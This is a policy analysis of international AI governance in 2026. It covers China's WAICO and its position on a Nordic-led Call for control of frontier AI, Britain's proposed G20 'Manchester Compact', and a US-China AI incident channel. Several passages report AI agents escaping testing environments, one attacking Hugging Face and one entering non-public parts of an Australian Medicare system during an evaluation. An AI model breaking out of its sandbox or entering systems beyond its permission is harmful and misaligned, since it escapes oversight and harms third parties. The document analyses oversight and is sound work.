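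Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

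Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the total had reached 38 by 9 November (Xinhua). China's legislature had approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. Guo spoke of moving the organisation towards actual operation, so when the Call came out in September, WAICO had a founding treaty and a host city but was not yet doing much.

Its planned work overlaps only partly with that of the institution in the Call. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists wider access to AI technologies and safe and ethical AI among the organization's objectives. Guo said the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The Shanghai conference that launched it also offered developing countries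 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), published by a Tsinghua University research centre favourable to the project. Those places could be useful to a ministry in Ethiopia or Laos, but they would not help anyone find out whether a new model can escape from its testing environment.

WAICO also complicates China's claim to put the UN first, because it operates outside the UN system, as the Chinese business news outlet Caixin Global (2026) points out. Chinese officials see no contradiction, and António Guterres gave them some support by attending the signing and calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Beijing evidently thinks that the UN can be the main channel without being the only one, and that China need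 not wait for the UN before founding an institution.

### How China's position compares with the three requests

China already meets part of the first request, since some testing is mandatory there.

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard for testing models requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the risks listed in the standard, and a separate set of questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the second set. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

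This is strict by the standards of the Call, and stricter than anything in American federal law. But the tests mostly cover other dangers, from undermining national unity to discrimination and breaches of copyright. The standard mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons and deceptive models only in passing. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public in China. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment, and a Chinese laboratory whose agents did the same would probably have broken other laws but not the Interim Measures.

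Chinese companies have voluntarily made broader promises. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found "distinctive similarities" between a set of Chinese AI safety commitments and those leading companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed the Seoul version, but the others accepted much the same content once it was in a Chinese document.

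China would find independent evaluation the hardest part of the first request. The Carnegie Endowment reported in June 2025 that the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's nearest counterpart to Britain's AISI, mainly represented the country in international conversations and did not seem set up to test models. Many of the world's "qualified evaluators" at that time would have been British or American.

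The second request, for common standards, shared incident reports and wider access to expertise, is the closest to Chinese policy. Fu asked for aligned standards two days after the launch, and the sentence about countries "across all regions" resembles the language of his speeches. Sharing incident reports would be harder. Rules from 2021 require companies that discover a flaw in their own software to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and prohibit anyone from passing an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A useful report on an AI agent that had broken into a network would often include such a flaw. Chinese officials could remove this obstacle if they wanted to, and they were discussing notification of AI incidents with Washington that same week.

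China's position fits the third request well on the institution itself and on standards, but its fit with the rest is unclear. Xi's early warning and emergency response could lead naturally to a meeting of states when a model crosses a capability threshold, but he did not say who would decide that it had. Verification is missing from China's position. Xinhua's account of Fu's speech does not mention it, and the 2023 initiative supports an institution without saying that it should be able to check anything.

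China therefore agreed with more of the Call than the United States did. A short reservation about verification would have covered most of China's disagreement with the text, but the organisers offered no way to sign with reservations.

### Why China might have stayed out

Some have suggested that China did not sign because the organisers, Norway and Finland, are NATO members, but this seems unlikely to be the reason. Norway was a founding member and Finland joined in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while China has stayed close to Russia. However, China had already signed AI texts in NATO countries, including the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in 2023 and the Paris statement of February 2025. It was not on bad terms with the organisers either, since Xi had received both Støre and Stubb in Beijing in the autumn of 2024. Kazakhstan, Singapore and South Africa all have good relations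 with China and evidently did not see the Call as a NATO project.

The Call imposes no limits, so China's reluctance to accept limits that the United States refuses does not explain why it did not sign. China would surely reject real limits on those terms, because Chinese developers are some months behind the American leaders and have trouble buying the best chips, and a rule that slowed them alone would be hard to defend in Beijing. But China could have signed the Call without restricting its developers, then pointed out, accurately, that Washington had not signed. It got that contrast in Paris, where it signed and the United States did not.

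Timing might have made signing less attractive to China in September. CRI's *중국 대표 "AI의 더 나은 방향·더 선한 방향으로의 발전 촉구"* (2026), a Korean-language page from China's state radio, reports that Xi landed near Washington on the afternoon of 23 September to begin a state visit. Signing two days earlier would have put Xi in a coalition that Trump was about to dismiss from the UN podium, and Chinese diplomats prefer to avoid disputes in the weeks before a summit. But Beijing was not holding back all criticism, since Fu spoke of digital hegemony in front of Kratsios on the day Xi arrived.

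Chinese officials would probably point to their preference for bodies in which every state has a seat. Fu has made this argument for years. In December 2024 he said that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, and that China opposed imposing their rules on others (China Daily (2024)). The Call came from a self-selected group and went to the other UN members as a finished text. But its third request asks all UN member states to build on bodies that China supports, so a government that cared only about universal membership had a good reason to sign. China also takes part in smaller forums when it suits its interests, and WAICO had 38 members in November, fewer than a fifth as many as the UN.

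Whether China helped to write the text seems to matter more. Its diplomats attended the Bletchley and Paris summits, but attendance does not always lead to endorsement. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China attended a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024 and declined to endorse the result. Yet two months later Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China accepted that principle in a sentence it had negotiated with the United States. Similarly, Chinese companies wrote their own version of the Seoul safety commitments. The Call offered no such negotiation, at least after its launch, when leaders could endorse the text but not change it.

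WAICO gave Beijing a further reason for caution. China had just persuaded 37 countries to join that organisation in Shanghai. By signing, it would have been asking them to explore another one, probably with a different headquarters and with Europeans in a leading role. Both organisations would want to influence standards. Fu used part of his Security Council speech to invite more countries to join WAICO, which suggests he wanted them to focus on it.

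This was a reason to be lukewarm about the Call, but it did not rule out signing. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai in July that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI, and he signed the Call in September. The signatories also welcomed "recently launched initiatives" on the risks of frontier technologies without naming any, so a Chinese diplomat could have claimed that WAICO was among them. Tokayev had much less at stake than Xi, however, because he was joining WAICO and the Call rather than leading either.

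Verification is the most serious possible objection, but there is little evidence about it. Outside evaluators with real access could learn how Chinese companies train their models, and some of those companies may also work for the military. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing office, reported that models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, were less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat Chinese government narratives. The US commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether "independent evaluation" would also be used against Chinese companies.

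But CAISI could run those tests because DeepSeek publishes its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Many of China's best models are open in this way, so outsiders can test them after release without permission and with fuller access than most American companies give. China also accepts intrusive inspection when it has helped set the terms and other countries face it too. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China helped negotiate. If China objects, it is more likely to object to one-sided verification than to verification in general, and a text without American support could easily look one-sided to Beijing.

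Sceptics doubt that these details matter much, because they see China's support for the UN as positioning. Outlook Business described WAICO as a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules, and Caixin Global saw it as a sign of China's ambition to lead on global standards. Sceptics argue that developing countries, many of them friendly to China, have a majority in the UN, and that because the United States has rejected UN governance, China can look responsible by comparison when it praises it. They also argue that a framework that needs "broad consensus" will take years, and that Beijing could block consensus if it disliked the result. On this view, China gives up nothing by supporting the UN, and it kept quiet when a group of governments proposed a specific institution with verification powers.

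The sceptics have a good point. The Call gave China an easy chance to back up three years of speeches, and China did not take it. But the missing signature is weak evidence of bad faith, because nobody knows whether the organisers asked for it, and great powers seldom volunteer to sign statements by smaller ones. China also makes its own companies test their models and file them with a regulator, which it would not need to do if it used safety only as a diplomatic theme, even if many of those tests protect the Communist Party more than the public.

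A week after the launch, the Irish Times wrote that China "is not opposed to international oversight" of AI within the UN framework. That leaves open how much oversight it would accept. A draft agreement that China had helped to write, with inspections that also applied to American laboratories, would be a better test than the Call. No one had presented China with such a draft by September 2026, and because the United States refused to discuss one, Chinese officials did not have to say how they would respond.

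## The United Kingdom: proposing its own route through the G20

The day after the Call came out, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered to broker an agreement on frontier AI that the United States and China could both join. He told the General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham had not signed the Call, though it contains much of what he asked for in that speech and other things he has asked for since. He does not seem to have explained why he didn't sign. Most likely he expected that signing would annoy Washington, whose cooperation he needed, and bring Britain little in return.

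### What Burnham proposed at the UN

Burnham had been prime minister for nine weeks, and this was his first speech to the Assembly. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* quotes the main passage on AI. He offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its position as America's closest ally, its deep ties with the EU, its work with China, India and Brazil, and its seat on the Security Council. He had also mentioned the expertise of AISI, the government's testing body, to reporters before the speech, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

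Burnham told the Assembly that the common standards would ensure "the transparency and access we need". He did not specify what kind of access, but he probably meant that government testers should have access to models that companies have not yet released, because British officials had already told AI companies to give them full visibility of new models and had threatened to legislate. Burnham said he would introduce new laws if he needed them to protect the British people, as *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026) reports.

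He chose the G20 as the venue. Its members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and they mostly use it to discuss the world economy (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). The presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it sets the agenda and steers the drafting. Britain will host the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027.

Burnham referred to the Call once, without naming it. He said Britain's plan would take in "welcome initiatives from others" and gave Norway's proposal as an example. He did not mention Finland, and he treated the Call as material for a later text that Britain would steer. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian news agency report, described the Norwegian and Finnish initiative as equivalent to his. The comparison is fair for their aims, since all three leaders wanted common standards and more openness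 from companies. But Burnham did not propose an institution or verification, which are the most ambitious parts of the Call.

### Criticism at home

On the afternoon of 22 September, before Burnham spoke, the Press Association reported that the government was facing calls from British critics to back the initiative (Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

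Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who had been chief secretary to the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, made the most pointed criticism. He called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and said Burnham should have joined them. He said the government would want to stay in step with the United States partly because Britain has "special access" to American models through AISI, but he did not think this was a good enough reason. He saw nothing to prevent Britain from signing, and suggested that it should then offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply the text.

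Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, went well beyond the Call. In his party conference speech, he asked for a global treaty to pause the development of superintelligent AI and for a new international AI safety agency.

The House of Commons committee that covers business and science was already considering legal requirements close to the Call's first two requests, although the prime minister had not endorsed the Call even as a non-binding statement. The committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing on 13 October. Its questions included whether the law should require companies to submit their models to independent safety testing before release, and whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

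Burnham's friendly line about Norway is the closest thing to an official reply to the critics. It suggests that he did not object to the Call's aims, but it does not address Jones's point that Britain could both sign and broker. Starmer's government had at least given reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, when it said the declaration provided too little "practical clarity on global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

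### Why Britain may have stayed out

There are four plausible explanations: Burnham wanted good relations with Trump, he wanted to act as a broker, AISI depends on access to American models, and Burnham's new government had not settled its own AI law. Each of these is better documented than its connection to the UK not signing. Only Jones, who was outside the government, publicly connected any of them to the Call.

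The circumstantial evidence best supports the explanation that Britain wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump. Burnham was due to meet the president for the first time as prime minister on 22 September, one day after the call's launch. Stanciuc reports that Burnham planned to reassure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach to AI. Burnham told reporters that warnings from experts had made him think again, but that he did not want to become a "doom-monger". Signing a document titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* the day before would have made that reassurance awkward to deliver.

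Burnham also announced a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), published that morning, the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They are to use AI to detect threats to critical infrastructure, "from sea lanes to air space", and to make sure that British and American systems can operate together. Burnham repeated the announcement in his UN speech, a few hours after Trump had rejected any global scheme to control AI. Stan's *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* (2026) points out that he gave no further detail there.

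The partnership mattered to him for its own sake. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that military AI is a British priority and that the new government had "doubled down" on it in the weeks before their October article. A government with that priority has more to lose from American displeasure than Ireland or Latvia has.

But the partnership itself was probably not at risk. It builds on AUKUS, the submarine and technology pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and Australia signed the Call. Canada signed too, although its economy depends on the United States far more than Britain's does. Both governments evidently thought that Washington would tolerate a signature on a non-binding text. If Burnham was more cautious, he was probably thinking of the first impression he would make on Trump and of what he would later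 ask Trump to accept in the G20.

Jones's explanation, that AISI needs access to American models, is more credible than its source alone would suggest, because AISI can test frontier models only if companies let it. The government set it up in 2023 and has never given it the legal power to demand a model. Without early access, its staff would be testing products that millions of people were already using.

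The American companies probably would not have cut off that access because of the Call. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted common standards, and their companies gain credibility when a respected government body examines their models. The threat, if there was one, would have come from the White House. The Trump administration had used export controls against an American AI company in June, and could in principle use the same powers to stop companies from showing unreleased models to foreign officials. There is no evidence that anyone in Washington made such a threat, but a cautious civil servant could have thought of the possibility without prompting.

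This explanation does not entirely fit what the British government did. It threatened the companies with legislation in the same month, which it is unlikely to have done if its main concern had been to keep them happy. It seems to have felt more confident pressing American companies than contradicting the American president.

Burnham told the whole Assembly that he wanted to be a broker, which gives him a respectable reason not to sign. A mediator who has already endorsed one proposal will find it harder to persuade the other parties that the draft is open to change, and the Call includes an institution that Washington was certain to reject. By not signing, Burnham could go to the G20 without having to defend or disown that idea.

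Still, the argument is weakened by Britain's lack of neutrality. In the speech in which he offered to be an honest broker, Burnham called Britain America's closest ally and announced a military AI partnership between the two countries. Chinese diplomats will have noticed the partnership, and they probably learned more from it about where Britain stands than they would have from a signature next to Kazakhstan's and South Africa's. A signature might even have made Britain look a little more independent. Jones's suggestion that Britain sign first and broker afterwards was therefore quite workable with China, but it carried a real risk with Trump.

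The lack of settled legislation is the weakest explanation. Burnham's ministers had not decided what to require of AI companies, and a new government might reasonably hesitate to endorse "mandatory" testing before deciding whether to require it. But the signatories did not promise to legislate, and Burnham told the Assembly that new laws might follow.

This explanation also becomes less convincing over time, as does the possibility that Støre and Stubb never asked Burnham, who had been prime minister for nine weeks. The organisers left the Call open to other leaders, and by the end of November Burnham was describing the danger in stronger terms than the signatories had, but there was no sign that he had added his name. Unlike an oversight or a busy September, the concerns about Washington and the G20 can explain this, because they would apply until the Manchester summit is over.

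### From the UN speech to the "Manchester Compact"

Britain did not keep its distance from the organisers. On 12 November its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, met his Norwegian counterpart in Oslo and signed the statement of intent on AI that the Cabinet Office published the same day. The two governments undertook to explore six areas:

- computing infrastructure and new AI hardware
- AI for defence
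- AI security, including testing and evaluation
- international governance
- research and innovation policy
- the ways in which AI combines with quantum technology, biotechnology and robotics

Most of this is ordinary industrial and scientific cooperation, but the defence part involves the same British taskforce that works with the Pentagon, paired here with Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI. In AI security, AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, are to share good practice and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The governments also want international rules that are "more complementary and interoperable", meaning that a company should not have to satisfy two contradictory sets of rules.

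The statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and any cooperation depends on available resources. The Call is similarly non-binding. Britain was evidently willing to sign a non-binding document on AI with the Norwegian government within eight weeks of the launch, so its objection to the Call must have been to something more specific, such as the UN institution or being seen by Trump alongside the other signatories.

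Burnham set out his own proposals on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister in public. He said that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". AISI had written to him about the growing risks, and he asked it to publish the letter. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he had telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend to ask how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do.

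He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" around four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The last guardrail, public confidence, covers using AI for science and medicine and keeping it away from bad actors.

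| Subject | The Call | Burnham's proposals of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI must stay under human control | Humans "must always retain control over AI systems" |
| Testing | Companies carry out mandatory pre-deployment testing and accept independent evaluation | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks; AISI offers to evaluate models |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Developers report incidents quickly and tell governments and the public about risks |
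| Standards | Governments coordinate them, and a new institution may set them | AISI publishes details of proposed standards for the G20 to discuss |
| Capability thresholds | The institution convenes states when a model crosses one | No proposal |
| Verification between states | The institution enables it | No proposal |

Burnham's version is close to the Call but omits the word "mandatory" and the institution, the parts that Trump's officials would find hardest to accept. This is the best evidence that the British government agreed with the signatories about the problem but disagreed about what Washington could be persuaded to support. Burnham asks for more than the signatories on one point, because he wants developers to inform the public as well as governments.

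Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could give the signatories some of what a British signature would have brought them. He did not say how much AISI would share. It can easily teach its methods to evaluators in Nairobi or Singapore, but it may not be allowed to share what it has learned about an unreleased American model, because companies usually set conditions when they grant access.

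Burnham backed the proposals with a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the Budget added £500 million for a package that includes frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for public services. None of the measures he announced on 30 November would compel a company to hand over a model for testing. Downing Street said he was offering the companies help with evaluation and asking them to be responsible. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centres and providers of essential services, such as energy and water companies, report serious attacks within 24 hours. This duty falls mainly on organisations that suffer an attack, so a laboratory whose AI agent had broken into somebody else's network might not have to report it.

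A few days later in London, several large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible AI. The principles are named after the Scottish house where King Charles had brought people from the industry together two months earlier. The companies promise to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles concern fairness, human dignity and the environment.

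The principles reported in LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* came from the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and America, although the headline makes them sound like a success for the British government. LaCasse could not establish whether the principles bind anyone, and the article's summary of them is more about values than procedures. A company could believe that its model was safe and honest by design and still refuse to let an outsider check. For Burnham, the principles are mainly useful as a sign that the big American companies are willing to sign safety texts in Britain, but they do not bring him any closer to an agreement between governments.

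### Whether the G20 can do more than the Call

Chatham House, a foreign-policy think tank in London, has published arguments that support Burnham's plan and others that count against it. In December its researcher Alex Krasodomski argued that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it "needs the US and China on board" (Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*). An October article, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), focused instead on other middle powers. It argued that they increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it.

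The two recommendations are compatible in principle, since a country can organise a group of friendly countries before it negotiates with the superpowers. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, gives a reason for that order. No middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but together they can keep some real choice over the technology. The Call was an attempt to organise such a group, and Britain would have been one of its strongest members. Burnham has instead put negotiation with the superpowers first and hoped that friendly countries would wait.

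In March, Chatham House (2026) argued that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible" for now, because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation and the middle powers are struggling with a widening gap in capacity. It advised governments and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and to work out in advance how they would coordinate afterwards. If this is right, neither Støre and Stubb nor Burnham will get much from the superpowers until such a crisis has happened.

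Burnham can offer governments a part in drafting the text. A G20 text would have no more legal force than the Call, but all G20 members negotiate such texts, usually line by line through their leaders' personal representatives. This would address what was probably China's main difficulty with the Call, that it had no part in drafting it. Using the G20 would also take the matter out of the UN, which would remove one of Trump's complaints, and bring in the governments that have legal authority over nearly all the companies that build frontier models. A promise from the United States to make American laboratories report incidents would be worth more than the same promise from all the countries that signed the Call.

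However, any G20 member can block the result. Trump's officials have rejected global governance of AI in any forum, so they would almost certainly strike out an international institution or anything that looked like one. China might accept an institution but could resist verification. Only five of the G20's 19 member countries signed the Call (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye), so the signatories' ideas may not have majority support even before the bargaining starts. Norway, another signatory, is not a G20 member, but Burnham can invite it as a guest and probably should.

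Some of his guardrails could survive. China has said since 2023 that AI should remain under human control. Incident reporting has a fair chance too, because Washington and Beijing were already discussing notification in September. Independent checks have a better chance than Trump's speeches suggest. LaCasse reports that a White House task force expects leading developers to arrange partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, under commitments they made in September. The consequences of missing the deadline are unknown. An American delegation would struggle to call outside evaluation a globalist idea while its own government was asking companies for it, but it could still insist that each country choose its own evaluators.

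In Osaka in 2019, G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed non-binding principles that called for AI to be transparent, secure and safe. Hardly anyone refers to them now, and they had no visible effect on how companies tested the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Burnham could probably get a similar text in Manchester. It would have more powerful backers than the Call but less substance, and it would be a poor result for more than a year of diplomacy.

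Burnham needs detail to improve on Osaka, and AISI gives him an advantage in providing it. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, at the end of the American presidency of the group. If the United States and China agreed on what counts as a serious incident, or on how to test whether a model can break into a network, companies and governments could start using the agreed standards at once. Technical standards also give politicians less to fight over than a new institution does. China may still distrust standards written by a British security body with privileged access to American models, so Burnham would be wise to let Chinese experts change them.

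Burnham's larger precedent is the global financial crisis, when Britain "brought together the world's leading economies", as he put it in a statement that the Prime Minister's Office published while he travelled to New York. At the London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which agrees standards for banks and other financial firms. The board is not based on a treaty and cannot punish anyone. Its members, who include American and Chinese regulators, put the standards into their national rules and review one another's progress. A similar board for AI could set standards and help with verification, two of the three jobs in the signatories' third request, and it would not need the UN.

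The comparison with the 2009 London summit suggests that the G20 can build something useful, but that it may not do so soon. In 2009 the leaders had just seen large banks fail, and the American government wanted a coordinated response as much as anyone. In 2026 the American president calls predictions of an AI disaster a hoax. The London summit fits Chatham House's argument in March fairly well, since governments had shown little interest in coordinating before the crash and agreed to do so after it.

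If Washington refuses to cooperate, Burnham could publish a text without it. The other G20 leaders did this in Johannesburg in November 2025, adopting a declaration despite a US boycott of the summit. A Manchester Compact without Trump might still have the support of China, India, Japan and France, which the Call lacked at its launch. But publishing it would also cause the breach with Washington that Burnham has so far avoided.

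The G20 route is also slow. Leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, 14 months after the Call came out, and frontier models improve a great deal in that time. Burnham told MPs that nations must act urgently because AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. If he is right, November 2027 is late for a first agreement, and he has a stronger reason than he had in September to take up Jones's suggestion and sign the Call in the meantime.

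## The United States and China: a separate arrangement on AI incidents

On 24 September, three days after the Call came out, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Xi's state visit to the White House that the United States and China would set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The deal overlaps with the Call's second request, that governments share reports of serious incidents, but only these two governments would receive the warnings. Neither has said publicly what counts as an incident, and by early December neither seemed to have announced that the channel was working.

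### How the deal came about

Trump and Xi agreed to a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. On 4 September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American side. These would be the first official talks between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

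Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he left American export controls on chips out of the proposal, and that Beijing had not answered by the next morning. Støre and Stubb published the Call that Monday, a day after the proposal, so the proposal was not a reply to it. When Trump told the General Assembly on Tuesday that he rejected any global scheme to control AI, his Treasury secretary had already offered China limited cooperation on AI safety.

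The White House wrote in a fact sheet that the United States and China had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Chinese officials used almost the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI". Both sides also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

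China's foreign ministry (2026), in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, lists the AI agreement seventh of eight. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement light on details and reported no major breakthroughs from the summit.

### What the governments have left open

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

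EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what would qualify as a reportable incident or how either side should respond to an alert. The article describes Bessent as talking about incidents involving each country's own models. If the channel works that way, Washington would report what American systems had done but would not have to report attacks it had suffered. Nothing public requires either government to report anything or sets a deadline.

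The different names could also cause misunderstandings. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two announcements probably cover the same technology. But an American official could reasonably think an "SI incident" involves only the most advanced models, while a Chinese official might expect to be told about a much wider range of failures.

It is also uncertain whether a fuller text exists. On 22 September, Mark (2026), in *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper*, relayed a Japanese news agency's report that a written framework exists. This is weak evidence, and the framework is for the dialogue, so it may not include rules for the channel. Neither government appears to have published such a document.

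In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that these gaps are dangerous because, without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American AI agent accidentally entered the network of a Chinese electricity company, Chinese engineers would see a skilled intruder connecting from the United States. Washington could tell them it was an accident, but a spy agency caught in the network would offer the same excuse. To be convincing, American officials would probably have to hand over technical records, and the two sides have not said which records they would share. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those.

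A more basic problem is that one government may not answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

American and Chinese officials also held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that this channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how it had been staffed. The National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side. The Treasury leads the new talks, and its secretary is close to Trump and already negotiates with China on trade. This gives the talks political weight now, but they could end when the secretary leaves.

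### What has happened since September

On 28 September, China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Six weeks later, Bessent was still describing the channel as one the two countries were establishing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation there, while Xi asked for the two countries to work together on security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,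 Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements.

The military understanding extends the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to other major military action, but it has the same weakness as the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

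Bessent did not mention the incident channel in his reported remarks after Shenzhen. It is unclear whether officials held a separate meeting for the November exchange or counted the leaders' conversation as that exchange. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two countries kept competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. The talks went ahead anyway, which is modestly encouraging, since in earlier years a new chip restriction might have led Beijing to cancel them.

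### Who would hear about a break-in

An OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government system is a useful test case. The United States, where OpenAI is based, is part of the bilateral deal, and Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed the Call. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Albanese disclosed the case about three months later.

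If the same break-in happened after the US-China channel had opened, the American government would depend on OpenAI to tell it or on its own officials to find out, since the deal places no duty on companies. Officials would then decide whether the incident was serious. They might let it pass if they judged it by the damage, because the agent seems to have taken no patient records, but they would probably report it if they judged it by behaviour, because a model had left an exercise and entered a foreign government's computers.

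Even if American officials judged the case serious, they would have good reasons not to tell China. A useful alert would explain how the agent got in, which could give China a way into an ally's government system. It would also reveal that a leading American laboratory had lost control of a model. American officials would probably use the channel only if the agent had also entered Chinese systems or seemed likely to.

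Australia is not part of the channel. The United States could still call the Australian government as an ally, and probably would given how closely the two share intelligence, but Kenya would have less reason to expect a call.

Under the Call, governments would share the report, either directly or through a common body. Australia could then look for the agent in its other systems, and Singapore could check whether its health service used the same software. With the United States outside the Call, Australia could still report the break-in to the other signatories, but it would have only the evidence from its own servers. OpenAI would have the record of what the agent was trying to do and how it left the exercise.

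| Who would learn of the break-in? | US-China channel | The Call, if the US took part | The Call, with the US outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No provision for telling it | Yes, from the US government or a common body | Only if it detects the agent, or if OpenAI or Washington chooses to tell it |
| China | Possibly, if Washington judges the incident serious | Yes, if it took part too | Only if Australia shares its report beyond the signatories |
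| Other signatories, such as Kenya and Singapore | No provision for telling them | Yes | Yes, if Australia reports it, but without OpenAI's records |

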